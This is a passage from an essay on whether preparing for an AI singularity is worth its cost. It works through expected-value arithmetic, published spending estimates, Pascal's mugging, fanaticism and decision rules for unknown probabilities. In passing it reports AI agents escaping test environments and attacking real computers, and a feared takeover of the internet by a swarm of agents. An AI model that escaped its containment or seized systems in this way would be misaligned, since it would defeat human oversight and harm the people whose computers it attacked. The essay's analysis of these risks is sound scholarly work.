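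Chalmers replies that a topic can be less important than another without being unimportant. The world has enough people for a hundred to study the singularity while thousands think about the internet and millions about the environment. Even the economist Wim Naudé (2022), who calls the singularity "still science fiction" in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it possible enough to deserve some time and thought.

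That answers the objection as Dennett and McDermott put it, but a harder version remains. A researcher who spends a year on the singularity can't spend the same year on nuclear war, so the question is where one more researcher would do the most good. The first hundred people to study a neglected problem may learn a great deal, while the ten-thousandth will probably add little. The next researcher can therefore do more good on a minor problem that almost nobody studies, even if most researchers should work on a bigger one. By the same reasoning, Chalmers's remark doesn't show that anyone should join the field today, because far more than a hundred people already work on AI safety.

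Dennett's problem and Chalmers's have also become more alike. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet. A hospital that could run for a week without the internet would cope better with either such a takeover or a cut cable.

### What an action is worth

A simple formula shows what the case for acting depends on. Let p be the probability of a singularity, d₀ the chance of disaster if there is one and we do nothing, and d₁ that chance if we act. Let L be the loss in a disaster and C the cost of acting, both in the same units. Then

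expected gain = p × (d₀ − d₁) × L − C.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity, and a 10% chance that a singularity would kill everyone. Suppose also that a $10 billion programme would cut the 10% to 9%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the programme would save an average of 0.01 × 0.01 × 8.3 billion, or 830,000, lives at about $12,000 each. All of these inputs except the population are invented. The table shows how the result changes when one of them is varied at a time.

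| Change to the example | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 830,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance of a singularity is 50% | 41.5 million | $240 |
| Chance of a singularity is 0.1% | 83,000 | $120,000 |
| Programme cuts the risk only to 9.9% | 83,000 | $120,000 |
| Disaster kills a tenth of humanity | 83,000 | $120,000 |
| Programme costs $100 billion | 830,000 | $120,000 |
| Programme leaves the risk at 10% | 0 | – |
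| Programme raises the risk to 11% | −830,000 | – |

The programme saves 830,000 lives only on average. It will almost certainly save nobody, because there will probably be no singularity, or the singularity will turn out the same with or without it. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it saves everyone. Some people think it is wrong to treat this programme like one that reliably saves 830,000 people, and the worry grows as the probabilities shrink.

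Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. Someone who is certain of a singularity but can only cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 9.99% will also save 830,000 lives on average. People argue much more about whether the probability of a singularity is 1% or 50% than about whether a given programme would lower the risk of disaster by a full percentage point or a hundredth of one. Yet the size of that reduction makes a bigger difference to the answer and is at least as hard to know.

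Whether $12,000 is a good price depends on who is paying. American agencies will spend millions of dollars to save a life, so for them it would be a bargain. Charities that hand out mosquito nets save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who only wants to save as many people as possible should buy nets. The two options become equal when the chance of a singularity reaches about 2.4%, and above that the programme is the better choice. This donor therefore needs to know whether the probability is 1% or 5%, but not whether it is 50% or 90%.

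#### When an action backfires

A programme might also do harm. Suppose we think it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of disaster from 10% to 9% and a 40% chance of raising it to 11%. On average, it then lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and each expected life saved costs about $60,000. If the two chances are equal, the $10 billion saves no lives on average.

The formula also assumes that the programme doesn't affect whether a singularity happens, which may not be true. Methods that make AI do what people want also make it more useful, so companies may build more of it and build it sooner. If a safety programme cuts the risk that a singularity ends in disaster from 10% to 9%, but raises the chance of a singularity from 1% to 1.2%, the overall chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.108%. Raising the chance of a singularity to just over 1.1% would cancel the benefit. Most of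 the extra singularities in this example would be good ones, and someone who expects them to end poverty might accept the higher risk of disaster.

#### Paying people to think first

Chalmers concedes that thinking about the singularity may not improve the outcome, but adds that we can't judge whether it will until we have done a good deal of it. His argument holds up when we put numbers to it.

Suppose the $10 billion programme has a 1 in 20 chance of working as described, and otherwise does nothing. Buying it straight away saves 41,500 lives on average, at about $240,000 each. Now suppose a hundred researchers, who cost $20 million a year in total, could find out within five years whether it works. The study costs $100 million, and the world then pays for the programme only if it works. The average total cost falls to $600 million for the same 41,500 lives, or about $14,500 each.

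This depends on the researchers getting the right answer before the singularity happens, and on somebody being willing to drop the programme if they find that it doesn't work. If governments would go ahead regardless, the study only adds to the cost.

### Why inevitability isn't needed

None of these calculations requires a singularity to be inevitable, or even likely. If a government will pay up to $1 million to save a life, the $10 billion programme is worth funding if the chance of a singularity is above roughly 1 in 8,000.

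If a singularity were unavoidable, only efforts to shape it would be worth paying for, and they would become more valuable. With p equal to 1, cutting the risk of disaster from 10% to 9% would save 83 million lives on average, a hundred times as many as before. Most of that increase would already be present at a probability of 90%, and going from there to certainty would make the programme only a ninth more valuable.

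So a proof that a singularity is inevitable would matter mainly because it would rule out making one less likely. If the chance is 1%, an agreement that lowered it to 0.9% would save the same 830,000 lives as the safety programme, though it would also give up a tenth of whatever chance we have of the cures and the wealth. People who wrongly believe a singularity is inevitable would not consider such an agreement.

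A more extreme mistake is to conclude that nothing we do matters at all. Ancient philosophers knew this line of thought as the idle argument. Cicero describes it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. Someone who is ill reasons as follows:

1. If I am destined to recover, I will recover whether or not I call a doctor.
2. If I am destined not to recover, I won't recover whether or not I call a doctor.
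3. I am destined either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument got its name because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero notes that it works just as well without fate if it starts from truths about the future, as the argument about the sea battle does.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but still rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. His example of a simple fact was that Socrates will die on a certain day, which holds whatever Socrates does. It is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, because we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, we can't say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia "whether or not he has an opponent". Recovery may also depend on the doctor. If it does, the patient is destined both to call the doctor and to recover, and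 the first premise is false.

The philosopher Carneades was dissatisfied with this reply because it leaves everything, including the phone call to the doctor, governed by fate. He argued that some things are in our power, so fate can't govern everything. But we can see what is wrong with the idle argument without settling that dispute. Its first premise is that the doctor makes no difference, which doesn't follow from the patient being destined to recover.

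Chrysippus's distinction is useful for thinking about a singularity because the event and its outcome may be facts of different kinds. Perhaps machines will far surpass us whatever anyone does, but how they treat us may still depend on what we do. Still, his reply shows only that a doctor may help. Some diseases have no treatment, and we have to study the singularity to find out whether we can influence its outcome.

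### Counting only the people alive today

Some arguments for preventing a disaster rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments can't use such arguments, because that would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. They and Charles Jones have separately tried to show that the interests of people now alive are enough to justify prevention.

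Both calculations use the value of a statistical life, the standard tool of American safety agencies. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

#### Jones's estimate

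*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the danger from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by limiting their activities in response. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

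It wouldn't, so Jones builds a model to allow for this. AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If G is the total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^G.

People in the model care only about themselves, and Jones finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If people also give some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, for example drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs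 it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000.

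The model, at least in its March 2025 version, seems to weigh the benefit against one year of spending when the spending lasts for ten. Correcting this has the same effect on the best share to spend as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% figure would then apply to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% figure to a risk of 5%. For a risk of 1%, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, it would be best to spend nothing.

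Jones's broader point may still hold. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the danger was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though those estimates weren't specifically for the next ten years. Money may also be more effective than he assumes, especially the first few billion dollars. He repeats in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of his scenarios, but he told Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact number. It could easily be zero or several per cent of GDP once all ten years of cost are included.

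#### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

Shulman and Thornley ask a narrower question, whether one set of measures is worth the money to the United States. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. He gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord's AI figure follows the formula above, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

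Together these risks come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. They say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. They think these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that governments pay the full cost at once and that the benefit comes only after ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That leaves $646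 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of it would go to Americans who are already alive.

They chose these assumptions to be unfavorable to their own case. Their preferred estimate of the reduction in risk is 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

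The reduction in risk is the weakest number. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the measures are not worth the money if they reduce the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

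Their programme costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each one's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. In Jones's model, the same $1,200 would lower it by only about 0.005 points. They therefore assume that money is roughly ten times as effective as Jones does, which explains most of the difference between a programme that easily pays for itself and one that doesn't once we count its full cost. Jones is modelling much larger sums spent on AI alone, so both could be right, but neither has direct evidence of how much risk a dollar removes.

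Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI, and argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19. The total could therefore pass the test even if the AI research achieved nothing. To pass on its own, the $10 billion would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Their figures imply a risk from AI of about 1% over the decade, so the research would have to remove only about 1/700 of that risk. That seems a reasonable bet if the 1% is anywhere near right, and it doesn't depend on anyone's views about distant generations.

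### Insurance and smoke alarms

People already pay to insure their homes against unlikely disasters. Suppose a family has a house worth $300,000 and savings of $100,000, and one such house in 1,000 burns down each year. Their expected loss is $300 a year, but they might sensibly pay $400 for insurance, because losing three-quarters of what they own would hurt far more than the premium. If a given percentage change in their wealth always matters equally to them, they should be willing to pay up to about $550. Buying the insurance would still have been reasonable if the house never burned down.

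The comparison with fire insurance supports Chalmers's basic point that an event doesn't have to be likely to be worth preparing for. But an insurance company only pays for a new house after a fire, which it can do because most other customers' houses didn't burn down, whereas nobody could compensate humanity for its own extinction.

A smoke alarm is a better comparison because it lowers the chance that anyone dies. In the first worked example, a person has a 0.1% chance per century of dying in a disaster caused by a singularity. That is about 1 in 100,000 a year, close to an American's risk of dying in a house fire. If a $20 alarm halves the fire risk for a family of four for ten years, alarms save one life for every $100,000 spent. Few people think that is a waste of money, and the hypothetical $10 billion programme cost an eighth as much per life saved.

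However, the people who recommend smoke alarms can compare deaths across many thousands of recorded fires in houses with and without them, and the family can press a button to hear whether its alarm works. There are no such records or tests to support the claim that a programme would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%.

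## Objections to acting on small or unreliable probabilities

The case for acting on a small probability of a singularity rests on multiplying that probability by an enormous loss. But if that is enough to justify a sacrifice, anyone who can describe a large enough loss can justify almost any demand.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), named after Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In the story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a huge number of people.

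In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless we pay him. That number is finite, but too large for anyone to write out in digits. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. A third arrow gives a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has four arrows. He is almost certainly lying, but multiplying his number by any nonzero probability we could write out in digits still gives an unimaginably large result. Someone who maximizes expected value should apparently pay him.

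Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gets the same result with smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

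The obvious reply to the mugger is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. While they are still discussing money, Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If every tenfold increase in a promise makes it at least ten times less believable, the mugger can't improve his offer by promising more.

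Yudkowsky saw why this might not be enough. One standard way of assigning probabilities halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding an arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so the probability falls far less than the number of lives grows. Yudkowsky had no solution. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would lack that instinct.

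### Reckless and timid theories

The mugger exploits an attitude that philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it roughly as the view that, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the guaranteed one.

Most people at first think this must be false, but it is surprisingly hard to reject. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why with a story about a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him 10 years with probability 0.999, and he accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value.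 After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night.

Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. There are only three ways out:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory rejects one of the trades, and so holds that no increase in a reward, however large, could make up for some tiny fall in its probability.
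- A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Timidity is less sensible than it first appears. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. The machine is then modified to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This is clearly better. The next modification keeps the same chance of failure, but the machine now saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it fails. Since every change was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives must be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory implies that a conclusion of this kind is false for some numbers, though not necessarily these.

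Timid theories also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. The simplest such theory puts an upper limit on total value. If flourishing civilizations in distant galaxies had already brought the total close to that limit, ending poverty on Earth would hardly matter, which seems absurd.

Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward. They think reckless and timid theories are both implausible for many sorts of goods, but they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

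Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad choice. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He admits that his own intuition favours saving the one person, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

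These studies show that people wrongly ignore risks of around 1%, which matters when someone dismisses a singularity as improbable. They are much weaker evidence that we are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the figure Wilkinson suggests for the distant-future research.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler answer in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that because "you only live once", a human life is too short to take long shots often enough for them to pay off on average.

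Wilkinson replies that this objection is less convincing when we are trying to help the world rather than just ourselves. Countless people make such decisions, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. This reasoning works when the gambles are independent, as when a thousand laboratories look for cures for a thousand diseases. But if there is no singularity, every programme that prepares for one will have been unnecessary, so having many people take the same gamble doesn't make it safer.

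Ignoring small probabilities requires choosing a threshold, and the proposed thresholds differ enormously. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is around 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Ignoring every outcome below a probability threshold leads to strange results, wherever the threshold is set. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing. But if the largest number is a million, each outcome has a probability of about 1 in a million, so a person with Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them. What the rule ignores also depends on how finely we describe an outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold,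 but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. In Pruss's game, a person with Buffon's threshold would then ignore about a hundred outcomes at each end and value the rest normally. This improves the rule, but Beckstead and Thomas still consider it an extreme form of timidity.

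Repeated small risks are another problem for probability thresholds. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on each trip without a seat belt. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each trip separately will never wear one. Over 50,000 trips, though, the risk reaches 0.5%. The post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as a way to reduce this overall risk, and denies that doing so commits us to large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance. This is sensible, but it means we have to decide which risks to add together before applying any threshold.

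### Whether a singularity is too improbable to matter

The probability of a singularity isn't tiny in this sense. Even the 1% in Chalmers's reply to his critics is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and most of the forecasts are much higher. Giving a singularity a probability below 1 in 10,000 would require a strong argument that machines can't reach or greatly exceed human intelligence, or that people will stop them.

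Any one person's effort may still be very unlikely to decide the outcome. In the earlier example, a $10 billion programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, which is exactly Buffon's threshold. A $1,000 donation pays for a ten-millionth of that programme. If the benefit is proportional to the money, the donation has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference.

Monton's threshold is lower than that, so he could still count the donation. But a one-cent donation would fall below it, even though a trillion of them would pay for the whole programme. If everyone considered only their own cent and ignored it, nobody would contribute to a programme they might all agree was worth the money.

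EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares efforts to reduce such risks with voting. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $1,000 to the country on average. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold would ignore that chance and stay at home, and if all voters did so there would be no election. Few people think that voting for this reason is a mistake like giving in to Pascal's mugger.

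According to a forum summary of her paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, Petra Kosonen argues that the case for protecting the future holds even if we ignore tiny probabilities. She responds separately to the worry that a risk is too small and the worry that one person's contribution to reducing it is too small.

The comparison with voting is limited because voters know that somebody will win and that each vote for a candidate helps that candidate, whereas donors to a safety programme don't know whether there will be a singularity or whether the programme would help if there were one. The comparison therefore shows only that a tiny individual chance of success is not by itself a reason against acting.

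Some arguments about the future do resemble the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. He relies on plausible facts about how many people might live in the future and on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect their survival, so he needs no magic powers. An argument for AI safety faces the same objection if it works only by combining a tiny probability with trillions of trillions of future people. The estimates by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley avoid this objection because they count mainly or only people now alive.

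### Probabilities that nobody can check

A threshold is also of little use if we don't know whether a probability is above or below it. Our evidence may be too coarse to distinguish 1 in 100 billion from 1 in 100 trillion. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that this uncertainty is sometimes a good reason to treat a very small probability as zero.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to a singularity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

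A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of earlier superintelligences. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. We have no comparable theory of technological progress or government policy.

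Without records or a theory, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and point to a good track record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting the effects of superintelligence. Even a long track record can hide a tendency to exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different questions and always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. Under one common scoring method, detecting the difference with confidence would take around 100 million forecasts.

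That number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets obscures the small difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly a thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1% would be enough. People could collect that many, though it would take years, and the events would still be unlike a singularity.

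The complaint that these probabilities are unreliable is fair. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely about the danger from AI after months of argument. AI agents have since escaped from test environments and attacked real computers, which gives forecasters some evidence. But those systems were far short of superintelligence, so forecasters can't use the incidents to determine whether 1% or 20% is the better estimate.

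Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that democratic governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probability estimates. This is a stronger objection to banning a kind of AI than to paying for research, since governments routinely fund research that may lead nowhere.

### Why refusing to estimate is still a choice

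A government that declines to estimate the chance of a singularity still has to decide whether to spend the money. In the earlier example, the $10 billion programme was worth funding if that chance was above roughly 1 in 8,000. A government that turns the programme down without estimating the chance still acts as if it were lower than that, or as if the programme would work less well than its supporters think, and it may be right to do so.

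Finding the probability at which a decision changes is often easier than estimating the probability itself. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risks recommends starting with that threshold. If an action is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 8,000, people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 60% can still agree to take it.

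Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense at many levels of risk and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Preparing hospitals for a long internet failure would qualify.

As a general rule, however, requiring a policy to be helpful even if the risk is negligible is too strict. A smoke alarm isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible, but we buy one because we doubt that the risk is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that we know how often houses burn down. But their rule treats an unknown risk as if it were known to be negligible. One reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

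### Rules for choosing without a known probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can't settle on a single probability.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a singularity would cause a loss of 1,000 units if nobody prepared for it and 800 if people did. Preparing therefore saves 200 units, but only if a singularity happens. If we knew the probability p of a singularity, it would be worth spending up to 200p units on preparing. The table shows the most we could spend under each rule when we don't know p. The last three rules assume that p is between 1% and 20%.

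| Rule | Most worth paying |
|---|---|
| Treat a singularity and no singularity as equally likely | 100 |
| Make the worst possible outcome as good as possible (maximin) | 200 |
| Make the greatest possible regret as small as possible (minimax regret) | 100 |
| Pay only if it is better at every probability in the range | 2 |
| Make the lowest expected value in the range as high as possible | 40 |
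| Pay if it is better at any probability in the range | 40 |

Treating the possibilities as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how we list them. If we list only a singularity and no singularity, the chance of a singularity is a half. If we divide the first into a singularity this century and a later one, the chance rises to two-thirds, although we have learned nothing.

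Maximin ranks choices only by their worst outcomes. In this example, it would have us pay almost 200 units even if the chance of a singularity were one in a trillion, so a mugger could exploit it as easily as he exploits expected value. Under minimax regret, we compare each result with what the best choice would have achieved. If we pay 100 units, we regret 100 when there is no singularity, and if we don't pay, we regret 100 when there is one. In this simple case, the rule is equivalent to assuming a probability of 50%, which is a strong assumption for someone who claims to know nothing about the probability.

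The rules that use a range are more sensible, because we usually know something about the probability. Under all of them, preparations costing less than 2 units are worthwhile and those costing more than 40 aren't. Between these limits, the answer depends on how cautious the rule is. Narrowing the probability range from 1–20% to 5–10% would move the limits to 10 and 20 units, so even rough forecasts can be useful.

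All of these rules require judgement, since somebody has to choose the range of probabilities. If the range runs from 0 to 100%, preparing can be better than not preparing at every point in it only if preparing costs nothing.

### Not knowing whether an action helps

All these rules are harder to apply if preparing might make things worse. Suppose preparing could backfire, so that a singularity causes a loss of 1,100 units instead of 1,000. The worst possible outcome then comes from preparing, so maximin recommends doing nothing, however unlikely the backfire.

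Some people think this uncertainty solves Pascal's mugging. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. The commenter added that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause countless deaths in some world outside ours, but it might equally save countless lives, and nobody worries about typing it.

That is a good reason to ignore QWERTYUIOP, about which we have no evidence either way. But the mugger's threat is at least slight evidence that paying him would help. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny imbalance between them would outweigh everything else in the calculation, as Yudkowsky noted.

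When the stakes are less extreme, the chances of helping and harming have to differ noticeably. In the earlier case, the $10 billion programme might raise the risk of disaster instead of lowering it. A government that will pay $1 million to save a life should fund it if the chance that it helps is above about 50.6%. But nobody can reliably distinguish that from a 49.4% chance, at which the programme would cause 10,000 additional deaths on average.

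The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes cases in which we have no reason to expect an action to do more good than harm, or the reverse, from cases in which we have reasons for both and don't know how to weigh them. AI is a case of the second kind. A pause would give researchers time to make machines safer, but it might also hand the lead to a less careful developer, or let unused chips pile up so that progress is faster when the pause ends. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. Critics can fairly ask how they know this if the probabilities are as unreliable as they claim.

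Warnings can backfire too. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping to inspire the decision to start OpenAI. This effect is plausible even if Altman was teasing him.

Uncertainty about the direction of an effect doesn't favour doing nothing, because doing nothing also has unknown effects, as when a government lets AI development continue unchecked. But the uncertainty is a good reason to prefer actions that people can reverse, such as a six-week delay, over ones they can't, such as publishing a method for building more capable machines. Research into which measures work is also useful, provided that it doesn't make the machines more capable.

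The difficulty grows as we look further ahead. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether the far future is so hard to predict that short-term effects should decide our choices. He finds that, on some plausible assumptions, the case for giving priority to the far future depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which raises the problem of fanaticism again.

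Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's whole future may not exist. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If extremely good and extremely bad futures don't become improbable fast enough as they become more extreme, this sum has no definite total. Expected value theory by itself would then rank no action above any other. A person who counts only effects on people alive today doesn't have this problem, because those effects have limits.

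### If the danger never ends

Many people think preventing extinction this century matters more than almost anything else, because it would save all the generations that might follow. David Thorstad, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely, points out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this depends on what happens in later centuries. If they are as dangerous as this one, the future we save is likely to be short.

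His result takes only a few lines to derive. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk that humanity dies out in any given century. We count a century's value only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries on average. If we knew that humanity would survive this century, it would be worth this century plus everything expected after it, or

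v + V = v/r.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

If every century carries the same risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. At 1%, the cut raises the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point rather than two points, but the expected future it protects is twenty times as long. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

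People who want us to worry more about extinction often argue that the risk is high. Thorstad's result shows that this argument can weaken their case, because they can't claim both that the danger is high in every century and that reducing it now has astronomical value.

His conclusion doesn't depend on every century being equally valuable. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain is fv/r. At a risk of 20%, removing this century's danger would then be worth five times the value of the present century, which is still far too little for a Pascal's mugging.

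However, a tenth of a century is a great deal, because it means ten years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad's argument is an objection to claims of astronomical value. It does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculations, because those rely on saving people who are alive now.

#### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Humanity has recently acquired weapons that could destroy it, but it might later become much safer by settling other planets, building better institutions or using well-behaved superintelligence to prevent disasters. If only this century has the high risk r, and every later century has a lower risk s, the expected value of surviving this century is v/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

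fr × v/s.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% a century afterwards, removing this century's risk gains us 200 centuries' worth of value, compared with one if the risk stays at 20%. But the gain is this large only if the risk falls quickly. The table shows how the gain changes with the length of time the risk stays at 20%.

| How long the risk stays at 20% | Then falls to 1% a century | Then falls to 0.1% a century |
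|---|---|---|
| This century only | 20 | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 28 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Forever | 1 | 1 |

If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, humanity will probably die out before it ends, even if it survives this century. Anyone who expects an enormous benefit from reducing today's risk therefore has to explain why the danger will fall so far and so soon.

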